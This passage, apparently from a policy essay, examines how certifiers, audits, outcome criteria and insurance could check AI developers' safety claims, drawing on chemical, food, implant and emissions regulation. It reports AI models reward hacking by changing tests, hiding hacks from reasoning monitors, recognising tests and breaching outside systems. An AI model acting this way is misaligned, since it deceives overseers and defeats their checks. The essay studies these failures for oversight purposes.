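2. **Match each one to a test.** Nineteen have a test record. The other was an urgent repair late on a Saturday, which nobody tested.
3. **Compare versions.** Each version has a digital fingerprint, a code that changes if anyone alters the software. In one case the testers attacked version 2.2 of the filter, but customers received 2.3.
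4. **Check the dates.** The editing history of one test plan shows that someone raised the limit from three successful attacks to eight, the day after the testers recorded their seventh.
5. **Check the people and the hours.** The certifier compares the testers' timesheets with their log-in records and the organization chart, then interviews them without their managers present.
6. **Repeat some of the attempts.** The certifier picks 60 logged attempts at random, runs them against a stored copy of the filter and scores the answers again.
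7. **Follow up the failures.** Where successful attacks exceeded the limit, the certifier checks that customers did not get the release until a later round had met it.

The certifier would report problems with three of the 20 releases. A second certifier with the same access would probably find the same three, so the criterion is fairly concrete. The certifiers might disagree about whether to excuse the Saturday repair, but the developer could settle that by adding a rule that allows urgent repairs if testing follows within 48 hours.

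It is harder to write a rule that distinguishes 200 hours of determined attack from 200 hours of half-hearted testing. The logs help a little, because they show whether the testers kept rewording the same few requests.

A developer that passes would probably pose somewhat less risk, because testers find weaknesses that the developer then has to fix. How much less depends on the testers' skill and on the limit, and the criterion leaves both to the developer. The most worrying discovery, that the limit had been raised, came from the editing history. An auditor who read only the final test plan would have seen a limit of eight, seven successful attacks and a pass.

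### Evidence that planning rules can reduce harm

Some of the best evidence comes from the regulation of toxic chemicals. In the 1990s, 14 American states adopted laws that required manufacturing plants to review their use of toxic chemicals and plan how to reduce it. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) compared plants with and without this requirement, using several years of data on just over 31,000 plants. The regulated plants reduced the total weight of toxic chemicals they released by more than the others did. They were also more likely to change their production so that it generated less waste.

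Plants under the planning laws cut toxic chemicals by nearly 60,000 pounds more than comparable plants, according to related work by Bennear cited in Coglianese and Nash's *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*. For scale, the average plant in a later study, Bui's *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* (2011), reported releases of about 252,000 pounds a year, although the two samples differ.

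The Massachusetts law required plants to write plans but not to carry them out. In one survey, about 80 percent of plants still reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. A likely explanation is that using less of a chemical often saves money, but managers don't look for the savings until someone requires them to. This may not apply to AI, because a developer that discovers a weak filter usually has to spend money or delay a release to fix it, and so has less reason to act.

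Bui studied a wider range of state pollution-prevention programs, including advice, grants, awards and penalties. In data on 7,157 plants from 1988 to 2003, releases fell by about 12 percent when a state adopted such a program. Technical help and education worked best. Penalties for failing to report releases mostly had no effect, except for substances officials could easily monitor. Bui suggests that penalties had so little effect because regulators could not check the plants' figures.

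That problem also affects Bennear's results, since both studies used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database of figures that plants report about themselves. Some of the improvement could have been in the reporting alone. I think the effect is probably real, because the plants also said they had changed their production methods, though that evidence is also self-reported.

The evidence from food is encouraging but harder to interpret. After the Department of Agriculture introduced HACCP, Salmonella in meat and poultry fell by roughly 10 to 60 percent, depending on the product. Illness from the seven kinds of bacteria that federal health officials tracked fell by 23 percent between 1996 and 2001. Coglianese and Lazer caution that these before-and-after figures do not rule out other causes.

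Compliance was poor during the same period. When the department reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations at 44, mostly because the plants had not finished analyzing their hazards. Perhaps incomplete planning was still much better than none. But a certifier who applied the rule strictly would have failed nearly every plant, so the verdicts would have done little to help anyone choose between them.

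Voluntary schemes have a weaker record. Coglianese and Nash describe a federal program for metal-finishing companies that attracted about 300 firms, many of which had made their improvements before the program began. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also ran Performance Track, which rewarded companies with good environmental management. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, the agency could never show that members got better environmental results than non-members. Members differed mainly in valuing outreach and cooperation more.

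Assessment under California's SB 813 is also voluntary, so the companies that hire an IVO may mostly be ones that were already careful or that care about their image. If an assessment identified the careful companies, it would be useful to their customers even if it had not made anyone safer, but it would be useless if it only identified companies with good public relations.

Management-based rules are also not always better than the alternatives. *Offshore Oil and Gas Drilling* (Bennear, 2015) compared several countries' regulatory systems and found theoretical support for management-based rules, but the limited data cast doubt on whether they outperform detailed government rules.

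### Why box-ticking pays

Coglianese and Lazer use a simple model to explain when a company will plan seriously. Planning costs the company C. Carrying out the plan yields a payoff M, which may be negative and which the company learns only after planning. Left alone, the company plans if the expected payoff, E(M), exceeds C.

In their example, planning has a 10 percent chance of revealing a change that would save the company $1 million. E(M) is therefore $100,000, and the company will plan if doing so costs less than that. Now add a 10 percent chance that planning reveals a danger to the public, which the regulator will force the company to fix at a cost of $2 million. The expected payoff becomes:

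E(M) = 0.1 × $1,000,000 − 0.1 × $2,000,000 = −$100,000

The company is now better off not looking for problems. Likewise, a developer that must fix every weakness its testers find has a reason to hire mediocre testers and give them little time.

A penalty for failing to plan can restore the incentive to plan. If planning costs $50,000 and leaves the company $150,000 worse off on average, the expected penalty for not planning must exceed $150,000. If inspectors catch only one offender in ten, the fine must exceed $1.5 million. Even a large fine won't help if inspectors cannot tell a serious plan from a careless one, because the company will then write a careless one for much less than $50,000.

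Vague duties make careless plans easy to defend. Massachusetts required plants to show a "good faith and reasonable effort" to find ways of using fewer toxic chemicals. A consultant could sell the same plan to 50 plants, and an inspector would struggle to say which part of the rule it broke. The EPA's rule on chemical accidents listed eight situations that a plant's operating instructions had to cover, including emergency shutdown, so an inspector can easily see when the shutdown instructions are missing. But a long list can miss a plant's most serious danger, and it removes the flexibility that was the reason for regulating management. Some agencies compromise by keeping the binding rule general and publishing detailed guidance, although companies may come to treat the guidance as binding.

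Certifiers also tend to read documents when they should run tests, because reading costs less and takes less expertise. The FDA inspected seafood processors only about once a year and looked at a single product line. During about half of those visits the line was not running, so the inspectors could only review the paperwork. Three years after the seafood rules took effect, most processors still had plans that violated the rules.

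The Department of Agriculture had inspectors in meat plants all the time, but they could judge only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was any good. Staff at the department's two largest offices expected to need up to five more years to review all the plans. Similarly, an AI certifier without cybersecurity experts could confirm that a report on an attack exercise exists, has the right headings and is signed, but it could not repeat the attacks.

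Finally, companies can choose lenient certifiers. Coglianese and Lazer expected private certifiers to be at least slightly more lenient than government inspectors, because certifiers want to keep their clients. In AI, clients often help write the criteria as well. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, says in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that "a hundred percent of the time, I am co-working to help define good."

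Evaluators often have to work with the client. One of Chowdhury's clients wanted to know whether an AI assistant in a car would distract drivers, and no standard test existed. But a client who helps define "good" can steer the evaluator toward a definition that the client's product already meets. In the same article, Shea Brown of BABL AI says that clients can't tell which auditors are competent. They can still compare prices and ask who else has passed.

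### New York City's hiring audits

New York City has already tried requiring outside audits of AI. Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, applies to employers that use certain automated tools to screen candidates for hiring or promotion. An independent auditor must have examined the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

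The auditor calculates an "impact ratio", which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If a tool selects 30 percent of women and 50 percent of men, the ratio for women is 0.6. Competent auditors with the same data should get the same number. But the law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that posts 0.6 still complies. Federal employment guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, but the city chose not to require employers to meet that figure.

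Few employers posted anything. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether an employer with no posted audit has no such tool, has decided that its tool falls outside the law, or is breaking the law.

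Employers had little to fear from enforcement. The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, although each day of use can count as a separate violation. An employer with a poor ratio might worry that rejected applicants would use the published figure in a lawsuit, which could cost far more than the fine.

The New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) examined how the responsible city agency had enforced the law. The agency relied mainly on complaints and had received only two. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's information line, operators misrouted 75 percent of them. The agency had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, but the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

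The gap between one and 17 matters for certification because it concerns simple duties. Checking them did not require anyone to measure a dangerous ability or estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Two public bodies examined the same companies, but one examined them much more thoroughly. Even a clear criterion can produce different verdicts if nobody specifies how much checking it requires.

Illinois's audits of frontier developers should avoid some of these problems. The law covers developers based on their computation and revenue, which are harder to dispute than whether software "substantially" assists a decision. The auditor must also report on compliance with the whole safety framework. But Illinois sets no minimum level of safety, just as New York sets no minimum impact ratio.

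### The breast implants that passed

A company can also pass a procedural check by lying. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, filled many of its breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical silicone described in its documents. Around 300,000 women worldwide had PIP implants when the fraud was discovered in 2010.

European rules at the time let a company sell such implants once a private certifier had approved the design and the quality system, meaning the company's procedures for controlling production. PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, in 1997. Over about ten years, the certifier's staff made eight visits to PIP, all announced beforehand. They did not test implants or examine PIP's business records. Jean-Claude Mas, PIP's founder, later told French police that he had ordered employees to hide the truth from the inspectors. French officials discovered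 the industrial silicone when they inspected the factory in March 2010, after surgeons had reported an unusual number of ruptures.

The certifier was examining documents that PIP controlled. PIP's purchase records would have been harder to fake, because its suppliers had records too. If a factory sells 100,000 implants that each contain 300 grams of gel, it needs 30 tonnes of gel. An auditor who found invoices for only 10 tonnes of the approved kind would know something was wrong, even without understanding chemistry.

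A German woman who sued TÜV Rheinland made a similar argument about PIP's invoices and delivery notes. In 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, although they had to act if they saw evidence of a problem. But in 2021 a Paris appeals court found TÜV Rheinland negligent. The certifier could follow the procedure required of it without learning what was in the implants, and procedural criteria have the same weakness when certifiers apply them to companies.

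### Making the checks harder to fake

Unannounced visits are the most direct response to a company that hides things. The European Union now requires certifiers of medical devices to visit each manufacturer unannounced at least once every five years. If the certifier makes a single visit at a random time, a company that cheats for one of those five years has only a 20 percent chance of being visited during that year.

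How often a certifier should visit depends on what it is checking. Coglianese and Lazer point out that a plant may clean its work surfaces only when an inspector is there, but it cannot install a refrigeration system for one day. A control that requires two people to approve any export of a model's weights is also harder to stage for a visit, so a certifier could test it once or twice a year by trying an export. Staff could more easily read the alerts from a misuse filter only when a certifier is there, so checking that they read them every night would require frequent visits or continuous access to the logs. Surprise visits don't help when staff faithfully follow a weak procedure, since the certifier will find them following it whenever it arrives.

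Sampling raw records can expose false summaries. If a certifier picks 60 of a developer's test records at random, the chance of picking at least one false record is about 95 percent if one record in 20 is false, but only 45 percent if one in 100 is. The certifier also has to recognize a false record, so repeating the test is better than reading the entry. No sample can include a record that the developer deleted or never made. To find those gaps, the certifier needs a second source that the safety team does not control, as PIP's invoices would have been. The criterion for the misuse filter used the release system as that source. Computing bills could also work, because a developer that paid for 500 test runs but can produce records of only 300 would need to explain the missing 200.

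A certifier can sample every record honestly and still approve a test that was too easy. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that auditors should be able to define the metrics and criteria, instead of only confirming results from methods the company chose. This would stop a developer from testing its filter only against attacks the filter already blocks. It would also have caught the increase in the limit from three successful attacks to eight, because the auditor would have set the limit.

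The drawback is that two auditors may choose different metrics and reach different verdicts, as the two certifiers of the cyberattack claim did, so developers could pick the auditor with the easier test. Auditors could reduce this problem by publishing their methods and committing to a pass mark before they see any results, but someone would still have to stop developers from choosing among auditors. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to prevent developers from doing this. They also want urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

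An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that how auditors are paid matters a great deal. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true readings were higher. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a trial of 473 plants, run with the state's regulator. For some of the plants, the regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants then polluted less.

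The trial changed several things at once, so it cannot show which of them mattered most. It also depended on being able to measure the pollution again. When two auditors disagree about a chimney's emissions, one of them is probably wrong, but two careful auditors may disagree about whether a model gives "material help" to an attacker.

The same difficulty limits what regulators of auditors can do. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron and WorldCom accounting scandals to oversee the firms that audit American public companies. The AI body would write standards, with the government giving final approval, and could revoke the accreditation of auditors who fell short.

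Such a body could repeat parts of completed audits and punish auditors who never opened the logs. It could also ban conflicts of interest, which matters because AI auditors have no shared rules on independence, as Fathom notes. Fathom has a stake in this, since it promotes the kind of private oversight that would benefit from better rules, but Brundage and colleagues share its concern. The body could also send a second auditor to the same developer without revealing the first auditor's verdict, and publish how often such pairs agreed.

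With so few frontier developers, this work might involve only about a dozen audits a year, few enough to inspect closely. But an auditor with only three clients would lose a third of its business if one left, so the threat of losing accreditation would have to outweigh the threat of losing a client.

A body that oversees auditors would still have to decide what counts as a good audit. It could easily discipline a firm that certified a developer without repeating any tests, but would find it much harder to discipline one that repeated every test and failed to notice that the tests measured the wrong thing. The Department of Agriculture supplemented its inspectors' reviews of HACCP plans with laboratory tests of the meat for Salmonella, because a plant with perfect records can still ship contaminated chicken.

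## Could certifiers check results instead of procedures?

Many supporters of private certification want to judge AI developers by results, much as a Salmonella test checks the chicken rather than the plant's records. Government would state the results it wants, such as a low rate of fraud or no useful help for bioterrorists, and certifiers would find ways to verify them.

### A market for regulators

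Hadfield and Clark (2023) give the fullest version of this idea in *Regulatory Markets*. Gillian Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark works at Anthropic, a company that such a scheme would regulate. They argue that legislators cannot turn broad aims into technical requirements fast enough and so leave the job to industry standards bodies. But many of the choices involved are political, such as how much danger to accept in return for a useful product, and voters cannot remove the engineers who make them.

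Under this proposal, government sets the required outcome, either as a number (a maximum accident rate) or as a principle (no unjustified discrimination in hiring). It then licenses several private regulators, after checking that each one's methods achieve that outcome. AI companies must hire one of these regulators, but they can choose which one and can switch. The regulator writes detailed requirements, monitors its clients and penalizes violations. Government audits the results and can suspend or revoke the license of a regulator whose clients don't achieve the required outcome.

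Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* promotes a voluntary version, which companies join to earn a trusted signal and greater legal certainty. The builder, the tester and the standard-setter remain separate.

Supporters expect such a system to survive changes in the science because the goal can stay the same while the tests change. Suppose a law had required every developer to test its model with 500 multiple-choice biology questions. Once models could answer nearly all of them, the questions would no longer distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one. A law against helping amateurs make listed toxins would still make sense, and certifiers could replace the questions without asking the legislature. The Minnesota handout, *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, would require IVOs to keep updating their standards and methods.

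Competition is supposed to drive this improvement, but it encourages cheaper tests more than tests that find more faults, because finding more faults mostly costs the developer money. Hadfield and Clark therefore want private regulators to compete on cost and efficiency while government holds all of them to the required outcome. This works only if government can tell when a cheap regulator is missing problems.

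Private regulators may also have too few customers. Hadfield and Clark expect government to find it easier to supervise five or ten regulators than 1,000 AI companies, but that advantage largely disappears when there are only a handful of frontier developers. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that two or three companies could not support a competitive market.

### Who decides how to measure a result?

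Hadfield and Clark's approach works best where everyone can agree on what to count. A government that wants safer self-driving cars can count crashes per mile. For biological weapons, they suggest starting with the principle that a certifier's testing should warrant "high confidence" that state-of-the-art attacks on the AI model would not help non-state actors produce listed toxins. An expert group appointed by government would decide what "high confidence" and "state-of-the-art" mean, and might later replace the principle with specific metrics.

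This is a sensible way to begin, but the experts would be judging the quality of tests, because they couldn't wait for biological attacks to happen and then count them. Although the law would specify an outcome, anyone checking compliance would measure how a model performed against a red team. Certifiers would therefore still need criteria for a good red team.

Whether a system passes can depend on which measure the certifier uses. In another example, Hadfield and Clark imagine seven private regulators checking whether facial recognition works equally well for different groups. Three audit the training data, three run statistical tests on the system's output, and one uses jury-like panels of people. Each country licenses the regulators whose methods it trusts. A system trained on perfectly balanced data could still misidentify one group more often, so it might pass a data audit and fail an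 output test. Officials would have to know which method to believe, although private regulators were meant to make up for government's lack of technical knowledge. Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would need more experts of their own.

Fathom's separation of the tester from the standard-setter is also incomplete if the IVO writes the technical criteria it tests against, as in the Minnesota handout. Under California's deleted "demonstrable outcomes" standard, a public commission would have done more of that work.

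A government can choose the measure itself. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese standard for generative AI that requires developers to assemble at least 500 questions a model should refuse and at least 500 it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the first set and no more than 5 percent of the second. Without the second limit, a developer could pass by making the model refuse everything. Two certifiers with the same questions would probably agree on whether a model passes. But the developer supplies the questions, and a model can pass while answering 25 of the 500 it should refuse, which might be tolerable if those answers are rude remarks but not if they are instructions for making nerve gas.

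### An outcome criterion for the cyberattack claim

The invented developer says its safeguards stop unskilled people from getting material help with cyberattacks. A criterion based on the actual harm might be:

"In the 12 months after release, unskilled people carry out no more than ten attacks that each cost a victim over $100,000 and that they could not have carried out without the model."

This is close to what the public cares about. Suppose that police learn of 1,000 attacks of that size and identify the attackers in 40. Seized computers show that beginners who relied on the model carried out four of the 40. One certifier counts four attacks and passes the developer. Another notes that four is a tenth of the solved cases, estimates that such beginners carried out about 100 of the 1,000 attacks, and fails the developer.

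Neither approach is sound. Beginners may be easier to catch than professionals, in which case 100 is too high, but four is almost certainly too low because many victims never notice or never report an attack. A certifier would also have to decide whether each beginner could have carried out the attack with a search engine or a rival model. The developer might have replaced the model twice before anyone settled these questions.

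The certifier could instead count an event that comes earlier and leaves better records:

"Each month, trained reviewers examine a random sample of 20,000 real conversations and find working attack code in no more than five."

If the reviewers find four cases in 20,000 conversations, the developer passes. At 10 million conversations a month, that rate suggests about 2,000 failures a month, though because of chance the true number could be as high as about 4,600. Reviewers would need a rule for authorized security work, and someone would have to protect users' privacy, but two teams with the same instructions could reach similar counts.

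This criterion measures how well the safeguards work in ordinary use, which a laboratory test cannot do, but it doesn't measure harm. A thousand students asking for code to attack a practice machine may do less harm than one gang that spreads its requests over 50 accounts so that each conversation looks innocent. A certifier would need evidence that the counted failures lead to real attacks before treating a lower count as a sign of lower risk.

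### Thirty thousand years without a failure

Rare disasters are much harder to measure. Engineers faced this problem decades ago, when computers began to fly aircraft and protect nuclear reactors. NASA researchers Butler and Finelli showed in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that testing could not establish the very low failure rates such systems required. Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993).

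Suppose a law allows a model at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year. If the risk stays constant, the 3/n bound for clean trials also works with years in place of attempts. To support the limit with 95 percent confidence, a certifier would need about 3 × 10,000 = 30,000 years without a catastrophe, or about 263 million hours. Butler and Finelli similarly found that supporting a rate of one failure in 100 million hours takes more than 100 million hours of testing.

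A different statistical method does not help much. Littlewood and Strigini asked what an observer with no prior knowledge should conclude from a clean record. They found that a system that has run for any period without failing has only an even chance of running for the same period again without failing. By their formula, a system with ten clean years has about a 9 percent chance of failing in the eleventh. Reducing the chance of failure in the next year to 1 in 10,000 would take 9,999 clean years. Someone with good prior reasons to trust the system could be more confident, but nearly all of that confidence would come from those reasons rather than from the clean record.

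A developer also can't get around the problem by testing many copies of a model at once. Butler and Finelli calculated that, for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, 10,000 copies running together would take 114 years on average to produce one failure. AI developers can run more copies than that, but their customers can too, and more use lowers the failure rate allowed per conversation. If people hold a billion conversations a day with a model, limiting the annual chance of catastrophe to 1 in 10,000 allows one catastrophe in about 3.7 quadrillion conversations. Testing at a billion conversations a day would still take 30,000 years.

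Counting only dangerous occasions is more promising. Butler and Finelli found that testing could work for a system that rarely has to act and that engineers can test quickly. If ten capable groups a year try to use a model for a catastrophic attack, the safeguards can be allowed to fail in no more than 1 in 100,000 attempts. A certifier could support a claim that they meet this limit with 300,000 test attacks that all fail, which automated attackers could carry out. But each test attack would have to be as resourceful as one that a criminal gang had worked on for weeks. Littlewood and Strigini noted in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt then became whether engineers could trust the test equipment and the program that decides what counts as a failure.

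Fixing each weakness as testers find it lowers the failure rate quickly at first, because the faults that show up most often are the first to go, but progress then slows. In a military-style command and control system described by Littlewood and Strigini, increasing total testing almost 12-fold lengthened the average time between failures less than fourfold. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A red team that finds five easy jailbreaks in its first week and none in its fourth may have made the model safer, but it has learned little about weaknesses that take a year to find.

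Adding more safeguards can help, but by less than multiplying their failure rates suggests. If refusal training, an input filter and an output filter each miss 1 attack in 100, and their failures are independent, all three will miss only one in a million. Butler and Finelli warn against assuming independence, citing an experiment in which programmers wrote 27 versions of the same program and researchers ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independent programs would have. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are hard for everybody. A request disguised as a harmless homework exercise might likewise get past all three safeguards.

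None of this proves that a catastrophe is likely, since a model could be safe enough even if testing can't show it. Littlewood and Strigini also say they have not set a fixed limit on what tests can establish, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence. When the evidence falls short, they would rather have society openly accept a weaker requirement, at least early in a system's life, than have engineers claim more than the evidence supports. They warn against falling back on compliance schemes that give nobody a reason to learn more.

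### Harms that happen often enough to count

Outcome criteria are much more useful for everyday harms. If a chatbot gives dangerously wrong medical advice once in 1,000 answers, a certifier who checks 20,000 answers should find about 20 cases and can see whether a new version does better.

| Harm | What a certifier could count | What the count could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars crash | Crashes per million miles, compared with human drivers | Kinds of crash too rare to have happened yet |
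| A bank's AI approves fraudulent payments | Confirmed frauds per million payments | Frauds that customers never notice |
| A chatbot gives harmful answers | Harmful answers in a random sample of conversations | Harm that builds up over many conversations |
| An AI agent leaves the computers it may use | Confirmed breaches per 1,000 runs | Breaches that nobody detects |
| A model helps someone kill thousands of people | Almost nothing in time to be useful | Nearly everything that matters |

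Agent breaches are worth counting partly because they can be an early sign of something worse, but the count can easily be wrong. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, describe how Anthropic learned that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier. A contractor had accidentally connected a testing environment to the internet, and nobody noticed the intrusions until Anthropic reviewed its records after a similar incident at OpenAI. A certifier who asked for the number of breaches before that review would have been told there were none.

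A requirement to report breaches would not fix this on its own, because a developer that monitors its agents closely will find more breaches than one that barely looks. For the number of reported breaches to mean much, certifiers would have to check the monitoring too, perhaps by staging breaches and seeing how many the developer catches. That would partly be a check on procedure.

Existing tests have similar gaps. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* reports that speakers at its February workshop called current evaluations incomplete. Typical tests use a handful of prompts, but some failures appear only after hundreds of exchanges. Testers also tend to look for harms they already know how to measure. Fathom expects competing independent verification organizations (IVOs) to develop better tests, but concedes that the market for them does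 not yet exist at scale.

### When only the measurement improves

Once a company's profits depend on a number, it may improve the number without improving what it measures. Volkswagen did this with emissions from its diesel cars. Technicians ran each type of car on rollers in a laboratory, following a fixed pattern of speeds, and measured the nitrogen oxides in its exhaust. This outcome test was very concrete, since two competent laboratories would get similar readings from the same car.

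Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognized the emissions test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel and the pattern of speeds. The software ran the emissions controls fully during the test but weakened them on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit. The company sold about 11 million cars with such software worldwide before the EPA accused it in September 2015. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by putting measuring equipment in cars and driving them on ordinary roads.

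AI certifiers can copy that method by comparing a model's test results with a sample of its real work. They may need to do so even when the developer is honest, because a language model can learn to recognize tests and behave differently without anyone intending it. Volkswagen's software could recognize a test only because engineers wrote it to.

A training run at Google shows how a developer can spoil a measure by accident. Google was studying reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. For example, a model asked to fix a program might change the tests so that the broken program passes. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors can read it for signs of cheating. In this run, a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts also reached the model's written reasoning.

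Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with hacking became 61 percent rarer in the model's reasoning, while features that suggest hacking became 26 percent more common in its solutions. The share of its hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

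A certifier who read only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement, even though the solutions showed that the model had gotten worse. If the number of hacks grew by the same 26 percent, the number of silent hacks roughly quadrupled. The model still mentioned most of its hacks at the end, so the reasoning still had some value as evidence, but it had become a poor way to measure progress.

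This was a small run, separate from the training of any released model, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But the effect fairly clearly came from the penalty acting on the reasoning, because in a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect it, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before.

A certifier that relies on reading a model's reasoning could require the developer not to penalize the model for what it writes there. It could also keep some measures secret and change them often, so that the developer cannot target them and training cannot optimize for them. However, outsiders cannot check a secret test, and a developer that fails one cannot easily challenge it.

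### Putting insurers' money behind the verdict

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay republished by the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), objects that developers would usually choose and pay their own IVOs, which gives the IVOs a reason to be lenient. It proposes that governments instead require developers to buy liability insurance, because an insurer that underestimates a model's danger may have to pay the victims, while a certifier that passes a dangerous model keeps its fee.

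The developer would have to find an insurer willing to cover harm to outsiders. The insurer would examine the developer's models and safeguards, set a price and perhaps demand changes before providing cover. A careful developer would pay less, and one that nobody would insure could not operate. The price would reflect the insurer's judgment of the developer's safety, and the insurer would lose money if that judgment were too generous.

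Liability is a rule about outcomes, since a developer pays for the damage it causes, whatever procedures it followed. In its comments to the state, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), LawAI argues that liability grows automatically with the risk, so legislators do not have to keep updating a threshold. Liability also leaves the choice of safeguards to the companies, which often know the cheapest ways to reduce risk.

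Insurers may also care about safety measures that a single client would neglect. LawAI gives the example of a fire-resistant house, which protects the neighbors too. The owner has little reason to pay for the neighbors' protection, but a company that insures the whole street has reason to. Similarly, an insurer of several developers might pay for research on safeguards that all of them could use.

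### How would insurers price a catastrophe?

Insurers normally set prices from records of past losses. They are beginning to do this for small AI harms, or at least to expect enough claims to build a record. *The coverage gap* describes a policy for small businesses that Munich Re's HSB division launched in March, and lists water damage from a chatbot's faulty installation guide among the claims that HSB anticipates. But AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have sought permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*.

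There is no record for catastrophes, so insurers would have to rely on expert estimates. They could disagree as widely as the two certifiers who estimated the chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack, one at 1 in 20,000 a year and the other at 1 in 100. For $1 billion of cover, an insurer with the first estimate expects to pay out an average of $50,000 a year, and one with the second expects to pay out $10 million. The first insurer can charge much less, so the developer will buy from it.

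If the second insurer is right, the first has set its price too low, but it probably won't find out soon. With a risk of 1 in 100 a year, it has a 90 percent chance of going ten years without a claim. During that time it will look like the better judge of risk, and its managers will collect bonuses on the profits. Insurers have a stronger reason than certifiers to estimate the risk carefully because their own money is at stake, but they still lack the data to do it well.

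Insurance also covers losses only up to a limit. If a developer has $10 billion of cover and a catastrophe costs $1 trillion, the insurer pays 1 percent. The insurer will want to make the catastrophe less likely, but has no financial reason to care whether the damage is $20 billion or $1 trillion. The American nuclear industry had the same problem in the 1950s, when private insurers would cover only a small part of the possible damage. Congress responded in 1957 by capping operators' liability and promising public money above the private cover. A similar arrangement for AI would leave taxpayers, or the victims, with most of the losses from the worst catastrophes.

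Insurers can protect themselves by charging extra for uncertainty, excluding the worst events and inspecting their clients. The exclusions could remove coverage for the risks that the law is meant to address, so a legislature would have to forbid some exclusions. The inspections would require the same tests that certifiers need. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* notes that insurers cannot see which AI systems their clients use or whether the claimed safeguards exist, and that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature but never developed a good way to verify clients' security. A handful of frontier developers would be easier to inspect than thousands of businesses, but insurers with access would still need to know how to interpret test scores.

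Freedman, who runs Fathom, and Hadfield argue that verification would make insurance possible, because insurers now have no trusted outside basis for judging catastrophic risk. Verification may also need insurance. An insurer could hire an IVO and pay it for an accurate answer, which would remove the developer's influence over the fee. This is probably the best argument for mandatory insurance while evaluation science is immature, although an insurer competing for a large client might still prefer a reassuring answer.

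Developers could also insure each other. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) points to the mutual insurance schemes that many large American law firms have formed despite competing with each other. Under such a scheme, each AI developer would lose money if a rival caused a disaster, so it would have a reason to watch the rival's safety, and its engineers would know what to look for. But five developers cannot spread a loss large enough to bankrupt all of them.

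AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds as a way for investors to supply more capital. Investors would put up money as collateral and receive regular payments from the developer, but would lose money if a defined catastrophe occurred. A regulator could make such bonds compulsory, and their price would give the public a running estimate of the risk from people with money at stake. The contract would need to define the catastrophe, for example as a cyberattack that cost over $1 billion and in which the developer's model gave material help. Lawyers would have to agree on how to prove that the help was material before anyone could price the bond.

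## Can a certifier judge the developer's own safety argument?

Anyone who writes a procedural rule or an outcome target must decide in advance what makes a developer safe. Legislators could instead require the developer to argue that its system is safe enough, and have a certifier look for flaws in the argument. The developer knows its model best, so it is well placed to explain which dangers matter and why its safeguards are sufficient, but it also has the strongest motive to leave things out.

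Engineers call a developer's argument that its system is safe a safety case. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). The paper quotes a standard definition of a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. A safety case for a public chatbot therefore doesn't cover the same model working unsupervised inside the company. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers use the method to explain why they think a frontier system is safe enough to develop or release.

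### Claims, evidence and assumptions

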